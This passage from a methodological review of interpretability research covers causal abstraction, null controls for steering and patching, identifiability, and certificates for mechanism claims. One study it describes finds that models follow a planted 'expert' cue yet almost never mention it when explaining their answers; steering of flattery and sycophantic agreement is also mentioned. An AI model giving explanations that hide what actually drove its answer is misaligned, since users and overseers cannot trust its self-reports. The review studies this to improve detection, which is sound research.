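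A direction that has more effect than the whole state may still be right. Makelov and colleagues' residual direction had more effect (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), and several other checks supported it. Researchers can train a direction to match the whole state's effect, so a close match does not prove that the direction is right.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS belongs to a broader approach called causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's intermediate variables, proposes which part of the hidden state corresponds to each one, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

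In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, a network must say whether two comparisons agree. Given the items A, A, B and C, the first two match and the last two do not, so the answer is no. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For D, E, F and F, its result for the first pair is "no match". If we copy that result into its run on the first example, both results are "no match" and the answer becomes yes. A network that implements the algorithm should also change its answer to yes when a researcher copies over the corresponding part of its hidden state. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

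The variables may not correspond to individual units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then convert the state back. DAS normally uses a linear map that rotates or reflects the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits complicated nonlinear maps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

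- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, each input produces a distinct hidden state, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable from that state. Under the third, the map can always convert the swapped variables into a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, just as a flexible probe can learn a task from its labels. The result applies to swaps of values that actual inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice.

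The conditions are plausible but not certain. Sutter and colleagues show that the second condition almost always holds for untrained transformers if their numbers have unlimited precision, which real computers don't provide. The third can fail when a network's final layer is so narrow that some outputs can never be the most likely.

The proof does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments include them. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps to align Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the two-name task. At every size, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models with the algorithm, though less accurately, even though these models never learned the task. A perfect score with such a map therefore does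 not establish that the model implements the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

The test can fail if the maps are restricted to linear ones. On the task with two comparisons, linear maps did much worse at the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the variables were easier to manipulate in earlier layers. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps, which did almost perfectly at every layer. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

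Restricting the test to linear maps is justified only if the model stores the relevant variables linearly, which the test assumes and so cannot establish. The restriction also does not solve the other problems, because Makelov and colleagues' illusory directions and the inflated directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured all came from linear maps. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even a linear map was more accurate than the model, which they suggest may mean that the map had partly learned the task.

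Testing on new inputs is another way to limit what a map can do. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps for the names task had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. The proof guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

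## Controls that change only the identity of the variable

Almost any large change to a hidden state affects a model's output, so a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to one variable needs to know how much of it would have happened anyway. A variable-specific null is a control that the researcher builds by the same procedure as the test, but with the identity of the claimed variable removed. The evidence for the claim is then

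specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of its matched null.

If removing a direction for a variable changes the output by 10 units, and removing a direction fitted in the same way to meaningless labels changes it by 7, only the 3-unit difference is evidence about the variable. Hewitt and Liang use random tags to make the same kind of comparison for probes, and Klein uses placebo edits to make it for changes of wording.

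### An experiment with a known cause

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh tests this standard on models' explanations of their own answers. Each of the 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence that named a wrong option: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." This cue raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 per cent of their explanations, respectively.

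The cue clearly affects the answer, but a model that doesn't mention it may either ignore it while explaining and make up a reason, or use it without saying so. To look for the cue's influence inside the models, Eftekharizadeh always had them explain the answer X, and compared cues that named X with cues that named another wrong option, X′. The table lists the kinds of evidence that might show this influence, another possible cause of each result, and the control that tests for that cause.

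| Evidence | Other possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for producing any text | Other components of the same kind, from the same layers |
| States from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign states would change it | States from a run with a different cue |
| A direction predicts which option the cue names | The model encodes the option but does not use it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

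### Attributing an effect to components

In earlier work with a different cue, Eftekharizadeh traced the effect on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to a small part of the model. The top 24 of its 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. For explanations, this ratio was 2.42 at first but fell to 1.85 on separate questions, below the required minimum of 2. The effect was also only 0.57 times its standard deviation, and the required minimum for that measure was also 2.

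Even when the pathway is real, the method's results depend heavily on how the effect is scored. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of a single token, the ratio for answers fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect. The failure for explanations could therefore be due to the method as much as to the model.

Removing a component can also do more harm than removing a matched one without the component being specific to the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed attention heads from GPT-2 small one at a time while it completed repeated lists of words. Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 lists and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. But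 removing them also harmed the model's arithmetic. It harmed copying more, but the difference was not clearly greater than it was for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a larger replication planned in advance, p rose to 0.274.

### Generic and identity-specific transport

A patch from the answering run into the explaining run may change the explanation simply because it inserts foreign states. To separate this from an effect of the cue, Eftekharizadeh used two donors, which are the runs that supply the states. One had a cue naming X and the other a cue naming X′. If their effects are E_X and E_X′, then

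generic part: G = (E_X + E_X′) / 2,

identity-specific part: C = (E_X′ − E_X) / 2.

Eftekharizadeh measured these effects on the probabilities for the first word of the explanation, as a percentage of the change from actually switching the cue from X to X′. In the first test on Qwen3-1.7B, E_X was 19.4 per cent and E_X′ was 18.9 per cent, so G was about 19 per cent and C was close to zero. With only one donor, the effect of about 19 per cent would have looked like a substantial transfer of information about the cue.

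Even the generic effect was an artefact, because the patch had copied states from the cue's words onto unrelated words. After Eftekharizadeh aligned the prompts with a neutral sentence of the same length, C was −0.1 per cent, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.1. Eftekharizadeh calls the generic part clearly nonzero in the main text, but reports it in the appendix as −0.5 per cent, with an interval from −5.0 to 3.5. A cue recommending an option that did not exist had a generic effect of −5.3 per cent, but C was again close to zero.

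The same kind of test succeeded in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026). Patching a transformer at the position of a variable called D moved its answers towards the donor's when the donor and original inputs differed in D, but not when they differed in either of two other variables. A general disturbance would not produce that pattern.

The choice of null donor depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a control donor whose prompt follows the same rule as the main donor's but with different tokens. If patching from this control still works, the states carry something that does not depend on the tokens. That result would count against a claim about particular tokens but support a claim about the rule.

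### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh's main test looked for a direction that encodes the option named by the cue. For each question i, let dᵢ be the hidden state under cue X′ minus the state under cue X. The subtraction cancels whatever is specific to the question. Eftekharizadeh estimated a vector β for each option so that

dᵢ ≈ β_X′ − β_X,

and used this difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction v for new questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fit had an R² of 0.95 on questions it had not been trained on. Eftekharizadeh then removed the direction from the hidden state, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, and measured how far the explanation moved towards the one the model would give under cue X′.

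Eftekharizadeh used two controls. The first was a random direction, drawn to match the way the model's states usually vary. The second was a new direction fitted to the same states, with the option labels shuffled separately for each training question. The table gives the effects in Llama-3.2-3B as percentages of the effect of switching the cue.

| Random seed for the controls | Real labels | Scrambled labels | Random direction |
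|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

The real direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one with every seed, so a researcher who used only the random control might have concluded that the explanation depends on the cue. But the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50 per cent, so the result did not meet the criterion.

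Despite the failure, there is some evidence of an effect specific to the real labels, though it is much smaller than the raw figure suggests. The real direction's effect exceeded the scrambled one's by 0.11, 0.07 and 0.11 points across the three seeds, and the interval excluded zero for two of them.

### Why equal length is a weak match

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the researcher has in mind. It shows what an unrelated disturbance does, but it is unlike anything the fitting procedure would produce. A direction fitted to scrambled labels comes from the same states and procedure as the researcher's direction, so it also controls for their effects.

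Directions of equal length also disturb a model by different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that a model's sensitivity to different directions could vary by a factor of about 70. Their strictest control averages the differences between randomly paired states, which keeps the states' usual pattern of variation. Random directions are not always neutral either, since some models in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) drifted towards English after random disturbances.

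In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used both controls on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models. Adding a direction shifted the probability of the relevant answer the intended way by an average of 12.4 percentage points across 109 settings. For each setting, Raj drew 20 control directions of each type. The table shows the percentage of settings in which the real direction's effect was above the 97.5th percentile of the controls' effects.

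| Model | Random directions of equal length | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 79.2 |

Against random directions, 105 settings passed, and 79 passed against scrambled labels, which are the stricter control. If the real labels made no difference, fewer than 10 per cent of settings should have passed, so most of these effects hold under the stricter control.

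### What scrambling leaves in place

Raj's scrambled directions had an average effect near zero in every model, but individual directions may still have overlapped with the real one. Some may have pointed partly towards it and others partly away from it, so that their effects cancelled.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this overlap in Qwen3-14B, using a direction meant to stop the model agreeing with users' mistakes. They scaled this direction and random ones to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, rather than matching their lengths. The random directions still had 26.5 per cent of the real direction's effect on average.

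| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Share with a cosine above 0.5 | Number with a larger effect than the real direction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random, within the states' eight main directions of variation | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the real direction passed the first two comparisons but failed the third. The four scrambled directions that beat it all had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it.

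More data would not necessarily help. Luo and colleagues scrambled the labels by reversing the sign of each paired difference dᵢ at random and averaging the results. As the number of pairs grows, the part of this average that lies along the real direction u shrinks, but the average's total length shrinks at the same rate. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore approximately

root mean square of (dᵢ·u) / root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖,

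which does not depend on the number of pairs. The formula gives 0.606 for this layer, close to the measured 0.577. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

Overlap matters even more when a researcher removes a direction instead of adding one. Suppose the state lies entirely along the real direction, and the output depends linearly on the state's component along that direction and on nothing else. If a scrambled direction has cosine c with the real one, adding it has c times the real direction's effect, while removing it has c² times the effect. The effects of adding scrambled directions cancel on average because c can be positive or negative, but the effects of removing them don't, because c² is never negative.

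This could explain part of the result in Llama-3.2-3B. The scrambled directions there are weighted sums of the same differences dᵢ, and the options named by the cues account for about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences. With at most seven options, that variation fits in six dimensions. Each scrambled direction probably lies mostly in those dimensions too, so removing it would delete some information about the cue. If so, the control tests whether the contrast between X and X′ matters more than other contrasts between options, a narrower question than whether the explanation uses the cue. Researchers could check this by reporting the cosines, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

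A real direction for the wrong variable can also serve as a control. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found directions for 17 groups of diseases and added them while models read patients' notes. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the right direction raised the probability of the correct group by 6.9 percentage points, and 4.4 points remained after they subtracted the effect of random directions. They call the remainder specific to the disease group, but a direction that made the model favour medical content in general could also have a larger effect than a random one. Their results for written diagnoses are better evidence because they include a wrong-group control. The right direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in three models, while a direction for the wrong group made the models less accurate.

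### Checking the size of the edit

Eftekharizadeh later repeated the main test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction had no clear effect, but setting the state's component along v to the value it would have under cue X′ passed. This moved the explanation by 0.047 per cent of the effect of switching the cue, more than either control did with any of the three seeds. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of that shift.

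However, the edits were not the same size. The size of this edit is

|v·(h_X′ − h_X)|,

where h_X′ and h_X are the states under the two cues. Although every v had length 1, Eftekharizadeh had fitted the real one to predict the difference between these states, so the states naturally differed more along it. The real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. If effects are proportional to edit size, the scrambled directions had roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the real direction's effect per unit of edit, and the result might not have passed with equal edits.

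In the removal test on Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the scrambled edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so a difference in size does not explain that failure.

The result in the fourth model has another possible explanation. The answer is always X, so switching the cue to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer. The model may be responding to that disagreement rather than to which option the cue names.

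Researchers should also check that an intervention changes what they intended. Huang found that one natural way to program the removal of an attention head instead deletes part of the layer's combined output. The effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the top five heads by the incorrect measurements included none of the top five by the correct ones.

### Why a failed control does not show absence

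Eftekharizadeh requires a positive result to pass the control, but also requires that the edits be comparable and that the contrast isolate the right variable. If the control fails, the model's use of the cue is "not established", but this does not show that the model does not use it. The explanation might depend on a different direction, a nonlinear code or several positions at once, none of which these tests would detect.

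The ratio of the controls' effects to the real effect is also unreliable when the real effect is weak. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the direction had an effect of about 0.004 per cent, indistinguishable from zero, so the ratios ranged from 23 to 124 and had no useful meaning. Eftekharizadeh therefore checks whether the real effect differs from zero before interpreting the ratio. A further requirement, that the controls' effects be at most 10 per cent of the effect of switching the cue, was too loose to help, since the largest real effect was 0.28 per cent.

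A failed control can still put an upper bound on the size of an effect. In the patching test on Qwen3-1.7B, the interval for C ruled out identity-specific effects much larger than 2 per cent, at least through the route the test patched.

A failure is also more informative if the same test can detect an effect that is known to exist. Luo and colleagues ran their test on a direction that makes models continue English text in French, and the direction passed in both models they tested. But one part of the test, which looks at the prompts with the weakest response, has unknown power to detect real effects. When the direction against agreeing with mistakes failed that part, they did not treat this as evidence that the effect was absent.

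### Fixing the test before seeing the outcome

When a researcher tries many layers and reports the best one, running the null only at that layer does not correct for luck, because the null result was not also chosen as the best across layers. The same problem arises if the researcher keeps changing the method until something works.

Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop the method and choose the layer, a second to check it, and a third for a single final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent on the second set, with an interval that excluded zero. On the third set, the effect was −0.06 per cent and the interval included zero.

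*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in models' mathematics. It fixed the layers, the method, six predictions and the score each prediction needed to pass before computing any result on the test data. It explains that if researchers "measure enough things", "something will look like steering".

Eftekharizadeh chose each layer by how accurately the fitted vectors predicted the differences between states, which avoids searching for a layer where the intervention works. However, this criterion favours early layers, where the model has barely transformed the words of the cue. The chosen layer was 2 or 3 in all four models, but the explanation may depend on the cue mainly in later layers.

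Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead chose the layer and strength that worked best on half of their notes and reported the effect on the other half. In the Qwen models, the best layers were 60 to 85 per cent of the way through the network, even though the disease groups were about equally decodable at almost every depth. Testing on new notes guards against settings that worked only by chance, but the controls still used the layer and strength chosen for the real direction. A fairer comparison would also use the first half of the notes to choose the best layer and strength for each control.

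## Explanations that the available tests cannot separate

Every control excludes some confounds and leaves others. Devbunova's paired probe, for example, learned from prompts that separated being tested from exam layout, but it could still have recognised the prompts' sources. A sceptic can turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. To know what a model represents, a researcher must rule out every confound that could have produced the evidence.
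2. However many controls the researcher has run, someone can describe a further confound that would have passed them all.
3. Therefore, no researcher ever knows what a model represents.

The second premise is easy to accept, because confounds are easy to describe. The first premise is too strong, because it would also imply that nobody knows whether any drug works, and because on most accounts knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives.

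If we limit the first premise to near confounds, the second must be that there is always another near confound. The sceptic then has to show that the new confound often occurs in data or models like those under study. This is easy for Devbunova's probe, since all the prompts came from a few sources. In other cases there may be no near confounds left.

### Untested confounds and inseparable ones

A researcher could use new benchmarks to test whether Devbunova's probe detects sources. Some rival explanations are harder to tell apart because they predict the same result for every observation or intervention the researcher can make.

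Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different patterns of observations. In symbols,

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′,

where P_θ is the probability distribution of the observations when the quantity is θ. If two values give the same distribution, more data of the same kind will never show which is correct.

Suppose that a signal of 0 or 1 passes through two hidden units, each of which tries to copy it. The first copies correctly 90 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. The output matches the input if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

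0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Swapping the two units gives the same 0.70, so a researcher who sees only the input and output cannot learn which unit is less reliable, however many trials they run. If they can set the first unit's value themselves, the output will match it either 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a modest number of trials will show which. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a family of larger networks in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. If a unit is correct with probability p, they call 2p − 1 its fidelity, so the fidelities in the example are 0.8 and 0.5. Unless the experimenter intervenes on a hidden unit, recordings of the visible units, however long, depend on the hidden units only through the product of their fidelities.

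Even without an intervention, the researcher in the example learns that the two reliabilities combine to give 0.70. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the available evidence. Which hypotheses belong to the class depends on which tests the researcher can run. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but a researcher with a magnet can tell them apart.

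New inputs can also separate explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical English-to-Spanish translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two.

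### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network's behaviour allow only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

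XOR can be computed in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is true in the first, while both "A without B" and "B without A" are false in the second. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same standards but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

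They tried every circuit in the network, meaning every combination of units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its units as logic gates that fitted their activity, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved exactly as the algorithm's variables should when swapped between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

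The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates together reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so the tests are easy to pass, and some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

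Separate sets of neurons can sometimes have the same effect on a language model's answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked for the intermediate answer, in this example the film's main character. In 28 combinations of question and model, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba" in the example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to reverse the model's preference.

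Different circuits can reflect a shared mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying an earlier token. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, as if the models used separate mechanisms. But connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

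To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests distinguished the two. A researcher who named the exact connections in one Pythia circuit would therefore have claimed too much, but a claim about the computation the circuits share could still be right.

### Neurons that can replace one another

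In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny set of "hallucination neurons" predicts when a language model will give false answers. They found the neurons with a sparse probe, whose training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values so that most weights become zero.

A probe that penalises the absolute values of its weights divides weight arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same information. If two neurons always have equal values, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) therefore give the same predictions, and all have a penalty of 1. Penalising squared weights instead would favour (½, ½), which would have a penalty of ½, while the other two would have a penalty of 1.

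Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B. Across three sets of questions, their sparse probes selected 22 of the model's 348,160 feed-forward neurons. Of these, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers refitted the probes on random resamples of the data, the average overlap between selections was only 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. At most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked as high when the penalty was changed to use squared weights.

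The probes detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.811 on general trivia. The causal evidence is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with hallucination. Their significance test compared the results of switching off the selected neurons with those of the unaltered model, not with those of switching off random neurons.

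The results support the claim that some group of correlated neurons carries information about false answers, but not that these 22 neurons are responsible. Most of the real neurons are only partly correlated, unlike the two perfectly matched neurons in the example, so switching them off one at a time might still distinguish them. Cavus and colleagues did not try this.

### What a finite experiment can settle

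He and colleagues ask which claims about a network's mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials that takes. They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop running trials and assert a claim. The rule must keep the chance of asserting a false claim to at most α, usually 5 per cent.

The answer depends on a quantity they call D*. To find it, compare the network's actual mechanism with every mechanism that would make the claim false, and take the one that the experiment finds hardest to distinguish from it. D* is the average information per trial that separates the two, if the researcher divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way. He and colleagues prove that:

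- if D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, however many trials the researcher runs;
- if D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α) / D* trials on average, and researchers can approach this minimum when α is very small.

With α at 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 requires at least 300 trials and a D* of 0.0001 at least 30,000. In the chain of two hidden units, D* for the claim that the first is more reliable is zero if the researcher sees only the input and output, and positive if they can set the first unit. This distinguishes an inseparable confound from an untested one. More data from the same tests cannot remove either, but a new kind of intervention or input can remove an untested confound.

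He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that some set of at most k attention heads was enough to carry the answer to a task, such as naming a country's capital. To test a set, they replaced its heads' outputs at the last token with those from a second prompt. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer in more than a stated share of cases, such as 90 per cent. They recorded the claims and the expected number of trials in advance, then used newly drawn prompts.

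They certified 220 claims, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. If a claim were false, the procedure would certify it at most 5 per cent of the time. This is much stricter than estimating success on a fixed batch of prompts. In six smaller models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, an estimate from 100 prompts still supported asserting it 38 per cent of the time.

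A certificate does not show what the chosen heads represent, or that they are the only ones that would work. The patch could also act through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary prompts. The certificate's claim would still be true, because it concerns what happens when someone replaces the heads' outputs.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes far more work, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Excluding all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and excluding all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact number of heads needed, though more than one set of that size might be enough.

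### Weaker claims and stated assumptions

Researchers can respond to rival explanations by claiming less. Joshi and colleagues recommend matching each claim to one of computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence. If hidden states predict when a model refuses a request, researchers can claim an association. If changing those states changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the intervention has this effect on the prompts tested. They need still stronger evidence to claim what the model would have done on a particular occasion had its state been different.

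In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how they classified common verbs. For example, they placed "encodes" at the highest level, though they accept that researchers may use such words by convention to mean something weaker.

A weaker claim has fewer rival explanations, but even the right type of evidence can be confounded. For example, patching is the right type of evidence for a causal claim, but a patch may change several properties at once.

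*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that researchers list the assumptions that their causal conclusions depend on, test at least one, and say what would change if it failed. For activation patching, two such assumptions are that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. A critic would then have to say which assumption is false, instead of suggesting that something else might explain the result.

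Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They selected the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally show whether a paper had one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. The audits are therefore weak evidence about how common the omission is. Lin and Liu point out that the case for disclosure does not depend on the audits, but a disclosed assumption may still be false.

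### Judging explanations by their use

A more radical response is to stop looking for a single true account. Williams and colleagues note that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels, with no single correct level. They see no reason to expect a network to have a unique natural division into parts. Méloux and colleagues use an example from physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

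In their later "dead salmon" paper, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network. They judge it by how well it predicts the network's behaviour and the effects of interventions, compared with explicit alternatives. By this standard, thousands of explanations for an XOR network are not a problem if people can use any of them to correctly answer the questions they want to ask.

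Joshi and colleagues object that explanations can predict the same results on every test so far and different results on new inputs. For example, a probe that detects exam layout will fail on a test written as a customer's email, which is the kind of test a safety researcher might need it for. The pragmatic reply is therefore convincing when rival explanations make the same predictions for every input that matters to the user, but otherwise the researcher still has to find out which explanation is right.

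### Agreement between methods

Researchers often have more confidence in a result that several methods support. Whether they should depends on why each method might be wrong. If two methods each give a false positive 10 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will give one together only 1 per cent of the time. If the same flaw in the data causes all their false positives, that figure rises to 10 per cent, and the second method adds nothing.

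*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested directions meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model's failures were mostly in one class, so a direction from failures to successes also pointed from one answer to the other. Subtracting the average state for failures from the average state for successes produced a direction that mainly favoured one answer. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the states vary most, had the same problem. Because both methods used the same data, agreement between their directions would not have been evidence that either had captured reasoning.

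Different checks can also rely on the same intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz set twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. This reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same neurons on new questions reduced the lead by 24 per cent. All these results seemed to support the view that the neurons carried information about the answer.

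Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had taken on other questions about capitals, and the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relied on. Zeroing them on more questions could not have revealed this, but replacing their values did because it kept the neurons active and changed only which question the values came from.
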